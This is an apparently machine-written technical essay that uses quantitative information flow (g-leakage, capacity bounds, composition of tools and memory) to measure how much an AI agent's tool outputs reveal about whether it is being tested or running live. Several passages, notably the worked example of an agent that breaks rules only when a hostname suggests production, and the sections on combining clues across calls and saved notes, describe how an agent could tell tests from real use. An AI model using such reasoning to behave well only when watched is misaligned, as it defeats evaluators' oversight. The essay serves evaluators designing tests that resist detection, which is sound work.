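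That rule needs care because the size of the difference depends on the units. In the medical example, the difference is less than 0.007, but only because Alvim and colleagues scaled the largest gain to 1. If a correct "cancer" diagnosis were worth 125, the difference would be 0.83 and the ratio would still be 1.83. Multiplying all gains by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, and adding a constant to all gains leaves the difference unchanged. The difference is therefore most meaningful when the gains are in a real unit, such as dollars or hours of work.

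Negative gains cause problems for ratios. In the game where the agent can decline to name its situation, we could instead score a right answer 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. This changes only the scale, so the agent should make the same choices. But what it learns now raises its expected gain from 0 to 0.3, and the ratio is undefined because it divides by 0. In the 2019 paper, Alvim and colleagues allow negative gains for particular actions but require the best expected gain never to be negative.

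### Entropy as a gain function

Shannon entropy also turns out to fit this scheme. Instead of naming a situation, let the agent state a probability for each one. If it gave the true situation the probability q, its gain is log q. This is zero if the agent was certain and right, and very negative if it had almost ruled out the truth. The agent does best to state its honest probabilities, a fact that follows from Gibbs' inequality. Its expected gain is then

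V_g(X) = Σ p(x) log p(x) = −H(X)

The additive g-leakage is the fall in entropy, which is the mutual information, 0.54 bits for the hostname.

Guessing entropy, the average number of guesses needed to find the secret, works similarly. Each action is an ordering of all the situations, and the gain is minus the position of the true one. The best order runs from most to least likely, so the g-vulnerability is minus the guessing entropy. The additive g-leakage is therefore the average number of guesses saved, about 0.31 for the hostname. Alvim and colleagues suspect in the 2014 paper that no multiplicative leakage reproduces this measure in general.

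Mutual information is the value of an observation to a forecaster who earns a logarithmic score. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because reporting honest probabilities maximises the expected score. For agents that have to state probabilities, 0.54 bits is a good measure, but an agent that has to decide whether to delete records is rewarded differently. The logarithmic score also treats all situations alike. Alvim and colleagues (2019) object to this kind of symmetry because some bank accounts are more worth breaking into than others. The same is true of the systems an agent might find itself on.

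### The value of information

Decision theorists had calculated additive g-leakage long before 2012, under another name. They represent a decision by a utility function, which assigns a value to each action in each state of the world. A gain function is the same thing, and V_g(X) is the maximum expected utility of someone who acts on the prior. If this person can make an observation first, the maximum expected utility is V_g(X | Y). Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of sample information:

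EVSI = V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X)

In decision theory, the person calculating the value of information is usually the one who might pay for it, whereas in security a defender usually calculates how much someone else would benefit. Alvim and colleagues connect the two when they suggest measuring gains in money, so that an attacker can compare the additive leakage with the cost of the attack and decide whether to go ahead. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to delete records should look up the hostname only if the lookup costs less than 0.0775.

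Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built language-model agents that do this calculation when deciding whether to ask a user a question. The agent estimates a probability for each thing the user might want, then considers how each possible answer to a question would change those estimates. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience to the user. Dong and colleagues trace the principle to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

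In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with different costs per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of how much a correct answer was worth. In these experiments, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. Multiplying the gains by ten makes the additive leakage of an answer ten times larger but leaves the multiplicative leakage unchanged, so an agent that has to weigh a question against its cost needs the additive form.

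A fact can be important and still have no value for a decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory choosing a blend of ingredients. The price of glucose syrup has changed, which cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so a planner who never hears about the change loses nothing. The price of maltose has also changed, and that does alter the best blend.

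Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks with hidden facts of both kinds, which the agent could discover by asking a human or simulated operator. They computed the worst-case loss from not knowing each fact, whereas g-leakage uses an average. Both measures assign zero value to the same facts, those for which one plan is best whether or not the fact holds. Many tasks included pairs of facts that sounded equally important. In one task, a driver's 10:00 return deadline changed the best routes, but a second driver's 10:40 deadline did not.

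The four frontier models tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that did not, so their questions were only weakly related to the value of the answers. The g-leakage of an observation measures the best that an ideal observer could achieve with it. Current models can fall well short of that, even in choosing what to find out, so g-leakage should not be read as a prediction of what an agent will do.

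### Who chooses the gain function?

The obvious objection to all this is that somebody has to choose g, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose that the agent could check its privileges instead of looking up the hostname, and that the check reports administrator rights in P and ordinary rights in the other three situations. The two tools have almost the same mutual information, but they are useful for different things:

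| | Hostname | Privilege check |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Additive leakage: say whether it is a test | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| Additive leakage: name the exact situation | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Additive leakage: act freely or ask first | 0.0775 | 0.075 |
| Additive leakage: say whether it is P | 0 | 0.125 |

An operator could make either tool appear to leak more by choosing a suitable gain function. Such reversals occur even in simple cases. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that, for a player with two possible moves who sees a noisy signal, some changes to the noise raise the player's expected utility while lowering the mutual information.

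In the 2019 paper, Alvim and colleagues prove that every continuous and convex vulnerability measure is the g-vulnerability of some gain function, so anyone who adopts such a measure has still chosen a gain function, whether or not they write it down. Continuity means that a tiny change in the probabilities has only a tiny effect on the measure. Convexity means that extra information never hurts on average. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two distributions a password comes from, an attacker who sees the coin should do at least as well as one who does not.

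Measures without these properties can show a loss of knowledge when an agent receives information. Suppose we count an agent as knowing its situation whenever one of the four situations has a probability of at least 50%. Before the tool call, T has a probability of exactly 50%, so the agent counts as knowing. Afterwards it counts as knowing only if it sees a sandbox name, which happens half the time, so by this measure seeing the hostname reduces its knowledge on average. An agent can still use a threshold to decide what to do, as in the deletion example, where the gains imply that it should act freely whenever the probability of T or S is above 60%.

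Some comparisons hold for every gain function. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a theorem, proved in full by McIver and others, that channel B never leaks more than channel A, under any prior and any g, exactly when we can reproduce B by processing A's output. It is closely related to Blackwell's theorem in decision theory. A tool that reports only whether the hostname looks like production therefore never leaks more than one that reports the hostname itself. We can't reproduce the hostname from the privilege check or the reverse, so which of them leaks more depends on the task.

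An operator can also combine tasks. If an agent has to decide whether to ask first and, separately, has to say whether it is in a test, the additive leakages of the two tasks sum to 0.3775 for the hostname and 0.2 for the privilege check. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves a converse, that if information is worth more in one decision problem than in another, the first is equivalent to the second plus a further, separate decision. An operator who is unsure which decisions an agent will face can therefore include several, and the additive leakage will never fall as the list grows.

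Choosing whose gains to use is a harder problem for AI agents. In security, g describes what the adversary wants. An operator can write down gains for the task it has assigned, as in the deletion example, but the agent may be pursuing something else, and the operator may not know what. One response is to write down the gains of the agent the operator is worried about. Consider an agent that gains 1 by breaking a rule outside a test, loses 4 by breaking it in a test, where its developers would notice, and gets 0 for behaving well. Without the hostname, this agent does best by always behaving well, because half of all runs are tests. Once it can look up the hostname, it does best by breaking the rule whenever it sees a production name, which happens in 42.5% of the runs that are not tests. Its expected gain rises from 0 to 0.2125. With the privilege check it would rise to only 0.125, so hiding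 the hostname is more important for this purpose. If the operator cannot describe the agent's aims even this roughly, it has to use bounds that hold for every gain function.

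## Limits that hold whatever the agent already knows or wants

Every leakage figure for the hostname so far depends on a prior and, except for the basic measures, on a table of gains. An evaluator rarely knows either for a deployed agent. Alvim and colleagues (2014) describe the same difficulty in security. People do not choose passwords uniformly, for example, and someone's favourite dish may seem harmless to reveal until medical researchers link it to a disease. Researchers therefore calculate a channel's capacity, the largest leakage it can cause over all priors, all gain functions, or both.

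### The sum of the column maxima

Take an observer that has to name the situation exactly, with any prior. If C(x, y) is the channel's entry for situation x and observation y, the posterior vulnerability is

V(X | Y) = Σ over y of [max over x of p(x) × C(x, y)]

No p(x) is larger than the prior vulnerability V(X), so putting V(X) in its place can only increase the sum:

V(X | Y) ≤ V(X) × Σ over y of [max over x of C(x, y)]

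The observation therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most the sum of the largest entries in the channel's columns. If all situations are equally likely, every p(x) equals V(X) and the two sides are equal, so some prior reaches the limit. Hence

Capacity = log Σ over y of [max over x of C(x, y)]

For the hostname, the column maxima are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 2.1, so the capacity is log 2.1, about 1.07 bits. If an agent thought all four situations equally likely, seeing the hostname would raise its chance of guessing its situation correctly from 25% to 52.5%, a factor of 2.1. In the running example the factor was only 1.2, because the agent already had a good guess.

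The sum is 1 if the observation is independent of the situation, and it cannot exceed the number of situations, so with four situations the capacity is at most 2 bits.

### The Miracle theorem

The capacity just calculated is also an upper bound on the multiplicative g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. Smith and his co-authors proved this result, known as the Miracle theorem, in the 2012 paper that introduced gain functions. So the hostname can't multiply an agent's expected gain by more than 2.1, whatever the agent expects or is trying to do, as long as none of its gains is negative.

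To see why, suppose an agent doesn't have the tool and makes up a hostname instead. It picks a sandbox name with probability 0.8/2.1, a generic name with probability 0.5/2.1 and a production name with probability 0.8/2.1. It then takes the action that would be best if the tool had returned that name. In any situation, the tool returns a sandbox name with probability at most 0.8, so the agent makes one up at least 1/2.1 times as often as the tool would return it. The same holds for the other names. Since no action can lose anything, the agent's average gain is at least 1/2.1 of what it would be with the tool. The best strategy without the tool does at least as well as this one, so the tool can multiply the agent's average gain by at most 2.1.

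Issa and colleagues assume that the adversary wants to guess some fact U that depends on X, perhaps with extra randomness, and that the system's designer does not know what U is. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing any such U. For discrete X and Y, maximal leakage equals the capacity. It stays the same if the adversary chooses U after seeing the observation, guesses several times, or needs only an approximate answer. It is never less than the mutual information, which for the hostname is 0.54 bits.

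Under their definition, an ordinary goal can reach the limit even with the original prior. Suppose every run uses one of eight accounts, all equally likely. Four are in test harnesses, two are on staging copies, and the live system has one low-privilege account and one administrator account. Without the hostname, an agent trying to identify its account has a 1/8 chance of guessing correctly. With the hostname, it should guess a test account if the name is a sandbox name, the low-privilege live account if it is generic, and the administrator account if it is a production name. Its chance of being right rises to 0.1 + 0.0625 + 0.1 = 0.2625, which is exactly 2.1 times 1/8.

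The limit applies to the average over observations, and a single observation can exceed it. A bound by Zarrabian and Sadeghi implies that observation y multiplies the expected gain by at most the largest entry in its column divided by p(y). For a production name, this is 0.8/0.2125, or about 3.8. Because p(y) depends on the prior, so does this limit for a single observation.

The theorem doesn't cover negative gains, which is a more serious gap. For the agent that gains 1 by breaking a rule outside a test and loses 4 by breaking one in a test, the hostname raised the expected gain from 0 to 0.2125, so the ratio is infinite. We can make the theorem apply by adding 4 to every gain, which doesn't change the agent's choices. The expected gain then rises from 4 to 4.2125. The theorem would allow a rise to 8.4, but even perfect knowledge of the situation would bring only 4.5, so a limit on the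 ratio is useless for an agent like this.

### Limits on the difference

Alvim and colleagues also studied the largest possible difference between expected gains. This difference grows with the stakes, so they considered only gain functions in which each action's value varies by at most 1 between situations.

If the prior is known, the limit is easy to calculate. For each observation, add up the changes in probability between prior and posterior, ignoring signs, and halve the total. Then average over observations:

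Σ over y of p(y) × ½ Σ over x of |p(x | y) − p(x)|

For the hostname this gives 0.314. An agent can gain this much by buying a ticket that pays 1 when its situation is in a particular set, at a price equal to the set's prior probability. The hostname's additive leakage for recognising a test is 0.3, so it is nearly as useful for that as it can be for any task with stakes of this size. A tool that identified the situation exactly could add up to 0.656. The rule-breaking agent's gains vary by 5, so its limit for the hostname is 5 × 0.314 = 1.57. This is far above the 0.2125 it actually gains, because the limit has to hold for every agent with equally large stakes.

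The problem is harder if the task is to name the situation exactly and the prior is unknown. The worst prior always spreads its probability evenly over some subset of the situations. For the hostname, one such subset is T and P, the test harness and the live system with administrator rights. If the agent knows it is in one of these two, with equal probability, seeing the hostname raises its chance of being right from 50% to 90%, an increase of 0.4. If all four situations are equally likely, the increase is only 0.275.

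The number of subsets to check grows from 15 for four situations to more than a billion for thirty. Alvim and colleagues proved that deciding whether the difference can reach a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large tables. They did this by showing that a method for finding the worst prior would also solve set packing, a well-known hard problem of finding many sets, no two of which share a member.

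| What the limit covers | Largest ratio for the hostname | Largest difference for the hostname |
|---|---|---|
| All priors, exact guess | 2.1, easy to calculate | 0.4, NP-complete in general |
| All gain functions, known prior | 2.1, easy to calculate | 0.314, easy to calculate |
| All priors and gain functions | 2.1, easy to calculate | requires a search over priors |

The differences in the last two rows assume stakes of at most 1. For the last row, Alvim and colleagues eliminated the gain function from the problem but not the prior. *On the Additive Capacity Problem for Quantitative Information Flow* (Chatzikokolakis, 2018) returns to the problem.

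An evaluator with a large table can look at the chance of error instead. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) divides the chance of a wrong guess after the observation by the chance before it. The paper proves that this ratio is lowest when only two situations are possible and they are equally likely, so the evaluator only has to check every pair. For the hostname, T and P are again a worst case, and the chance of error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that has to name its situation therefore keeps at least a fifth of its original chance of error, whatever its prior.

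### Comparing two tools

Often an operator only needs to know whether one version of a tool reveals less than another. The test that covers every prior and gain function is again whether we can reproduce the first version's output by processing the second's. This result is called the Coriaceous theorem.

This condition is sufficient, because an agent with the second tool's output could do the processing itself. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) proves that it is also necessary. The proof treats each channel table as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The tables we can make by processing the second tool's output form a convex set. If the first tool's table lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the two, and the numbers that describe the surface's direction also define a gain function. With that gain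 function and all situations equally likely, the first tool leaks more than the second.

The statistician David Blackwell had proved the corresponding theorem about experiments in the early 1950s. One experiment is at least as useful as a second to every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first.

The theorem makes some privacy filters safe to install without further analysis. If a filter sees only the tool's output and shortens, merges or randomly changes it, the agent can't learn more from the filtered output than from the original. But the filter must not use any other information about the situation. Suppose an operator hides hostnames only on the live system, where the tool now returns "redacted". The other rows of the channel stay the same:

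| Situation | Sandbox name | Generic name | Production name | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, test harness | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| S, staging copy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| L, live, low privilege | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, live, administrator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column maxima now add up to 2.4 instead of 2.1. An agent deciding whether to delete records freely or ask first would benefit almost twice as much from the redacted hostname as from the unredacted one, because "redacted" always means that the system is live. The additive leakage for this decision rises from 0.0775 to 0.15, the most any tool could provide. But the redaction hides whether the agent has administrator rights, so neither version is safer for every purpose.

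Testing how well an agent can name its situation is not enough to establish that one tool is safer than another. McIver and colleagues give a pair of channels that we can describe as tools for an agent that is in a test, on staging or on the live system. The first tool names, at random, one of the two situations that the agent is not in. The second is an alarm that sounds with probability 3/4 on the live system and 1/3 elsewhere. Whatever its prior, an agent trying to name its exact situation never does better with the alarm than with the first tool. Now suppose that the three situations are equally likely and the agent only has to say whether it is on the live system. It can be right two thirds of the time with no tool or with the first tool, and 69% of the time with the alarm.

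The theorem also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. McIver and colleagues compare a channel that outputs the square of a secret prime number with one that outputs the secret multiplied by another, slightly longer prime. Both outputs determine the secret completely, so in theory the channels leak the same amount. In practice, taking a square root is easy and factoring a large product is believed to be very hard. An agent may have a similar problem with a hundred thousand lines of raw logs. A one-paragraph summary of the logs never leaks more in theory, but may well be more useful to an agent that would have missed the important line. Capacity is still a valid upper limit for such an agent, but the theoretical ranking of the logs and the summary may not hold.

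### Learning about one thing by reading about another

A tool that seems unrelated to the agent's situation can still reveal something about it when combined with what the agent already knows. In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from a table of average heights, even if the table has no data on him.

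An agent can make the same kind of inference. Suppose it calls a tool that reports whether a disk is nearly empty or nearly full and is right 90% of the time. The developers build a new machine for each test, so the disk is nearly empty in 95% of tests but in only 20% of other runs. The tool then reports a nearly empty disk in 86% of tests and 26% of other runs. If half of all runs are tests, an agent that knows these figures can guess correctly 80% of the time whether it is in a test. It would be right just as often using the hostname, even though the tool reports only on the disk.

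The Dalenius bound, proved by Alvim and colleagues, limits such leaks. Whatever correlations the agent knows, the tool can't leak more about the other fact than its capacity, which is the most it can leak about what it reports on. The disk check's column maxima are both 0.9 and sum to 1.8, so it can multiply the agent's chance of guessing any correlated fact by at most 1.8. In the example, the factor was 1.6.

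The bound holds because the agent's situation affects the report only through the state of the disk. In any situation, the chance of a given report is an average of its chances for an empty and a full disk, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The column maxima for the situation are therefore no larger than those for the disk.

Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016) give an example of a correlation that reaches the limit in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*. A user's password is one of three letters, all equally likely. The user has to change it to a different letter, and an onlooker glimpses one of the two letters that are not the new password. This raises the onlooker's chance of guessing the new password from 1/3 to 1/2, and does the same for the old password, which the user still uses on another account. The increase is by a factor of 1.5, the most that the glimpse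 allows.

The Dalenius bound is especially useful for language models. They learn more correlations in training than any operator could list, but computing the bound requires only the tool's own channel.

### How much can one bit of observation unlock?

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked how much an observation can add to a system's power over its environment. In his set-up, the system receives a random goal and acts to bring about an outcome that depends on that goal. Optimization, in bits, is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome under the best policy. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits adds at most n bits of optimization.

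Wentworth disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. A system sends a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password, and the message gets through only if the guess is right. A system that can't see the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. A system that has seen the password transmits a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of optimization.

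This result is consistent with the Miracle theorem. Here the hidden fact is the password, and the gain is the number of message bits that get through. An observation that reveals the password has 2⁵⁰ possible values, and the largest entry in each column of the channel is 1, so the capacity is 50 bits. By the theorem, the observation can multiply the expected gain by at most 2⁵⁰, and in the counterexample it reaches that limit.

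The absolute increase has no such limit. With a billion-bit message, the same password would add nearly a billion bits. The earlier table limits this difference only because it assumes stakes of a fixed size, while a password can protect something of any value. Much the same applies to a short credential that an agent finds in a configuration file.

The theorem does not answer every version of the question, because bits of optimization are not always an expected gain. In a simpler example of Wentworth's, the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it does not. The system has no influence over the outcome unless it can see the bit, in which case it has complete control. Seeing the bit therefore raises optimization from 0 bits to 1, an infinite ratio. The chance of achieving the goal only doubles, from 1/2 to 1, which the theorem allows for one bit of observation.

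### Status codes and free text

No entry in a channel is larger than 1, so a tool's capacity is at most the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can return. A tool that returns one of eight status codes leaks at most 3 bits per call, though repeated calls can leak more. An evaluator can use this bound without knowing how the codes depend on the situation. If an agent is working for one of a million equally likely customers, a single status code can raise its chance of naming the customer from one in a million to at most eight in a million.

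Most of an agent's tools return text, which has an enormous number of possible values. A reply of 1,000 characters, each one of 64 symbols, can take 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ values, so the limit is 6,000 bits, far more than it takes to identify the machine, the company and the employee who set up the run. If the evaluator cares only about the four situations in the running example, the limit is 2 bits however long the text is, but that is as much as a tool could leak by simply stating the situation. A tighter limit requires knowing the actual channel, which is how likely each kind of reply is in each situation.

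An operator can also reduce the number of different replies an agent can receive. Issa and colleagues found that, roughly speaking, grouping values together limits maximal leakage better than adding independent noise to each one. But having fewer possible replies protects specific facts much better than general ones. With eight possible status codes, an agent learns very little about which of a million customers it is working for, but two would be enough to reveal whether it is in a test.

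## Tools, memory and repeated observation

The calculations so far cover a single observation. A working agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job and choose each one based on earlier results. It also summarises what it has read and leaves notes for later sessions. The same tables can handle most of this, but some convenient assumptions no longer hold.

### Calling the same tool again

Suppose that each of the agent's commands runs on a fresh machine. A second lookup then returns a new hostname, which depends on the situation in the same way as the first and is otherwise unrelated to it. The probability of two names in a given situation is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, the test harness returns a sandbox name 80% of the time, so it returns two in a row 64% of the time. Multiplying by the prior and taking the largest entry for each pair of names gives the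 agent's chance of naming its situation:

| Two hostnames, in either order | Best guess | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and sandbox | T | 0.32 |
| Sandbox and generic | T | 0.16 |
| Sandbox and production | S | 0.04 |
| Generic and generic | S | 0.04 |
| Generic and production | L | 0.0625 |
| Production and production | P | 0.08 |
| Total | | 0.7025 |

The chance was 0.5 with no lookup and 0.6 with one. A third lookup would raise it to about 0.755. The second lookup adds slightly more than the first because a pair of names can identify a situation that no single name can. A sandbox name followed by a production name proves that the agent is on the staging copy, because only that copy shows both.

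Kawamoto and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 10% of runs are tests and a tool reports whether the run is a test, correctly 90% of the time. One report doesn't help the agent guess, because even if it indicates a test, the two possibilities are equally likely. The agent can still do no better than always guess "not a test", which is right 90% of the time. With two reports it can be right 97.2% of the time, because two that indicate a test make a test nine times as likely as not. Each report alone has a min-entropy leakage of zero, but together they leak log 1.08, or 0.11 bits.

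Adding up the min-entropy leakage of separate calls does not give an upper limit on the total. Adding up mutual information does, if the readings are independent once the situation is known. For two such readings, Kawamoto and colleagues prove that the sum of the min-entropy leakages plus the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest prior probabilities is a valid upper limit. For the two hostnames this limit is 2.53 bits, which is no help because the true leakage is 0.49 bits and even complete certainty would be only 1 bit. The limit works better if the analyst first discards very unlikely situations. In one of their examples, with ten readings, this gives a limit of 0.74 bits when the true leakage is 0.13 bits.

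With enough lookups, the agent becomes practically certain of its situation. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, prove that leakage approaches its limit exponentially fast, at a speed that depends on the two situations that are hardest to tell apart. The relevant measure is the Chernoff information between two rows of the channel:

Chernoff information = −min over λ of log Σ p(y | x)^λ × p(y | x′)^(1−λ)

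The sum is over observations, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. The result is zero if the two rows are identical and infinite if no observation can occur in both situations. If the result is c bits, then after many observations, each further one multiplies the chance of confusing the two situations by about 2^(−c).

| Situations to tell apart | Chernoff information | Chance of confusion multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
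| T from L or P | 2.32 bits | 0.20 |
| S from L or P | 0.74 bits | 0.60 |
| T from S | 0.32 bits | 0.80 |
| L from P | 0.08 bits | 0.95 |

An agent that has to identify its exact situation must tell L from P, which differ only in how often they show each kind of name. Its chance of error eventually falls by about 5% per lookup, so halving it takes about 13 lookups. An agent that only needs to know whether it is on the live system can ignore the difference between L and P, and its chance of error eventually falls by 40% per lookup. This is consistent with the distinction Taylor and colleagues draw between min-entropy leakage, which approaches its limit at exactly the speed of the pair that is hardest to tell apart, and g-leakage, which may approach its limit faster.

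More observations help on average but not in every run. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record and each published answer is false with probability 1/6. Someone who reads that a participant has no record can believe it with probability 5/6. If a second, independently altered copy of the answer contradicts the first, that probability falls back to 1/2.

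### Clues that only work together

Many observations are not independent. Suppose half of all runs are tests and a login page shows a red or blue banner. Each week the operator tosses a coin to decide which colour marks a test, and a note in the agent's memory records the result.

| Note in memory | Banner in a test | Banner in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Red means test | Red | Blue |
| Blue means test | Blue | Red |

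The banner is red half the time whether or not the run is a test, so the tool leaks nothing on its own. The note is the same for every run that week, so it also leaks nothing on its own. An agent with both can identify every test, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1/2 to 1.

This structure is called exclusive or. Kawamoto and colleagues use it to show that their leakage bounds can fail when one output depends on another. The two sources leak 0 bits each and 1 bit together, measured by either min-entropy leakage or mutual information.

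There is no correct way to divide this bit between the tool and the memory. Whichever source the agent reads second supplies the whole bit. An experimenter who removed one source at a time would credit each with the full bit. If instead red always means a test and the note records the banner's colour, each source leaks 1 bit on its own, but the experimenter would credit neither, because removing either one leaves the total leakage unchanged.

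An operator who audits tools one at a time could therefore approve both the banner and the note and still let the agent identify every test. The capacity limit does hold if the operator calculates it from everything that affects the banner, including the weekly code. The banner has two possible colours, so it can add at most 1 bit.

Some security protocols deliberately use exclusive or. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) discusses the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a participant announces either a secret bit or its opposite, depending on a coin toss. The announcement reveals nothing as long as the coin stays hidden. An operator who randomises what an agent sees must likewise keep the random codes hidden, and a long-term memory that records past codes can expose them.

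### Choosing what to look at

An agent usually decides which tool to call next. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, give each available action its own channel. A strategy, like a decision tree, specifies the next action after each sequence of results. The observer knows the prior and all the channels, and each result depends only on the secret and the action, not on earlier calls.

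Leakage here means the average fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty can be measured by any continuous function that extra information never raises on average, such as Shannon entropy, the average number of guesses or the chance of error. Min-entropy leakage does not fit this definition directly, but the strategy that minimizes the chance of error also maximizes min-entropy leakage.

To see what choosing adds, allow the agent two calls and two tools, the hostname lookup and the privilege check, which reveals only whether it is in P. If the agent looks up a hostname first, its second call contributes as follows to its chance of naming the exact situation:

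| First hostname | Second call: hostname | Second call: privilege check |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Generic | 0.15125 | 0.125 |
| Production | 0.13125 | 0.1625 |
| Total | 0.7025 | 0.6875 |

The totals are for agents that fix both calls in advance. An agent that can adapt chooses the call with the larger figure in each row, for a total of 0.73375. After a production name, it checks its privileges, because its main uncertainty is whether it has administrator rights. Otherwise, it looks up another hostname. Checking privileges after a sandbox name would be pointless because P is already impossible.

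An agent with only one call does better with the privilege check, which gives it a 62.5% chance of being right, than with the hostname, which gives it 60%. But an agent with two calls that starts with the privilege check has at most a 68.75% chance of being right. Choosing the most informative call at each step is therefore not always the best strategy.

The best strategy comes from working backwards, as the table did. Let Vₙ(p) be the best expected gain for an agent with beliefs p and n calls left. With no calls left, it is the g-vulnerability of p. Otherwise,

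Vₙ(p) = max over a of Σ over y of p_a(y) × Vₙ₋₁(p′)

Here a is an action, p_a(y) is the probability that it returns y, and p′ is what the agent believes after seeing y. This is a Bellman equation, in which the value of a decision depends on the value of the decisions after it. Boreale and Pampaloni write theirs in terms of leakage, so the value of an action is its own leakage plus the expected leakage of the best continuation.

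The method becomes expensive quickly. With ten possible actions and ten possible results for each, looking six calls ahead means considering a trillion paths.

Boreale and Pampaloni also prove a limit on how much adapting can help. If an adaptive strategy makes at most l calls, chosen from h different actions, a fixed list that repeats each action l times leaks at least as much. This is because the list includes every call the adaptive strategy might have made, and the order of the results does not matter. In the example, the list has four calls. The privilege check always returns the same answer, so two hostname calls and one check leak as much as the full list, and they give a 77.9% chance of a correct guess.

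In one example, an attacker wants to find a patient's row in a table of ten hospital records. An attacker who asks two questions adaptively learns 2.45 bits, while one who asks all three possible questions in a fixed order learns 2.92 bits. So if there are few possible actions, an evaluator can learn most of what matters from fixed lists of actions, which are easier to analyse.

The gap can be very large if there are many possible actions. In another of their examples, one of N envelopes contains a secret bit, and every other envelope contains the number of the one with the secret. An adaptive observer needs to open at most two envelopes, but a fixed plan has to include practically all of them. File systems often work this way, with a readme file that refers to a configuration file, which contains the address of a server. An agent that can run any shell command has far too many possible actions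 for the limit to be useful. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that if a formula describes the system compactly, even deciding whether any single action leaks anything about a one-bit secret is NP-hard.

With unlimited calls, an observer that adapts its actions to earlier results ends up learning no more than one that doesn't. Each can tell two situations apart unless every available action has the same probabilities of each result in both. If the privilege check is the only tool, the agent cannot distinguish T, S and L however often it uses the check, so its chance of guessing correctly never exceeds 0.625. A test can go undetected by an observer with unlimited calls only if no available action behaves differently in the test.

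### Summaries and memory

When a model replaces a long history with a summary, the summary is the output of a second channel whose input is the history, and the two channels in sequence form a cascade.

If the summary Z depends on the situation X only through the history Y, it can't leak more than the history, just as a filter can't leak more than the output it processes. This is the data-processing inequality, which holds for every prior and every gain function:

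V_g(X | Z) ≤ V_g(X | Y)

Taylor and colleagues prove the inequality for a wide class of measures. An observer who reads the summary holds a weighted average of the beliefs it would have had after reading each possible history. Since these measures are convex, averaging the beliefs cannot raise their average value.

How much a summary loses depends on the task. Suppose the agent looks up two hostnames, and the summary records only whether either looked like production. The agent's chance of naming its exact situation falls from 0.7025 with both names to 0.62 with the summary, partly because the summary no longer shows the combination of names that proves the agent is on the staging copy. The loss is much smaller when the agent is deciding whether to delete records or ask first. Its expected gain is 0.858 with both names, 0.842 with the summary and 0.75 with neither. The summary keeps 85% of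 the names' benefit for the deletion decision and 59% for naming the situation.

As with filters, the inequality does not apply if the summary draws on other evidence about the run, such as a sub-agent's own tool calls. However, Kawamoto and colleagues show that filtering one of several independent tools cannot increase their combined leakage if the filter processes only that tool's output. These results, like the leakage figures, concern averages, and *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* identifies analyses of single runs in which a strong form of the inequality can fail.

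A note that an agent saves for its next session is also a summary, so it can't contain more information about the situation than the agent's observations did. But without the note, the new session would start from the prior. If the situation is the same in both sessions, an agent that remembers one hostname and looks up another is right 70.25% of the time instead of 60%.

Memory thus lets an agent accumulate observations beyond one context window. Facts that rarely change, such as which company runs the system, are the most exposed, because an agent can collect weak clues about them for months. Limiting what each session leaks does not limit the total across sessions. A note can also make later observations informative, as the record of the banner code did.

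### When the situation responds to the agent

An agent's actions can change what its tools return. For example, a file it creates will appear in the directory listing, and too many failed logins may lock its account. If the situation itself stays fixed, an evaluator can account for this by treating the whole transcript as one observation and calculating a separate channel for each strategy the agent might follow.

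This no longer works if the situation depends on earlier observations. Suppose a tool returns a random request number, and a scheduler sends the agent's next task to the test harness if the number is odd and to the live system if it is even. An evaluator who compared request numbers with the situations of the next tasks would find a perfect match, even though the numbers are random. Changing the scheduler's rule would change the table, even if the tool stayed the same.

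Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi studied interactive systems of this kind, in which secrets and outputs alternate and influence each other. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that treating such systems as classical channels is not valid, because classical channels have no feedback. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), which summarises the three researchers' work, models them instead as channels with memory and feedback. It measures their leakage by directed information, a quantity that Massey introduced. Over n steps it is

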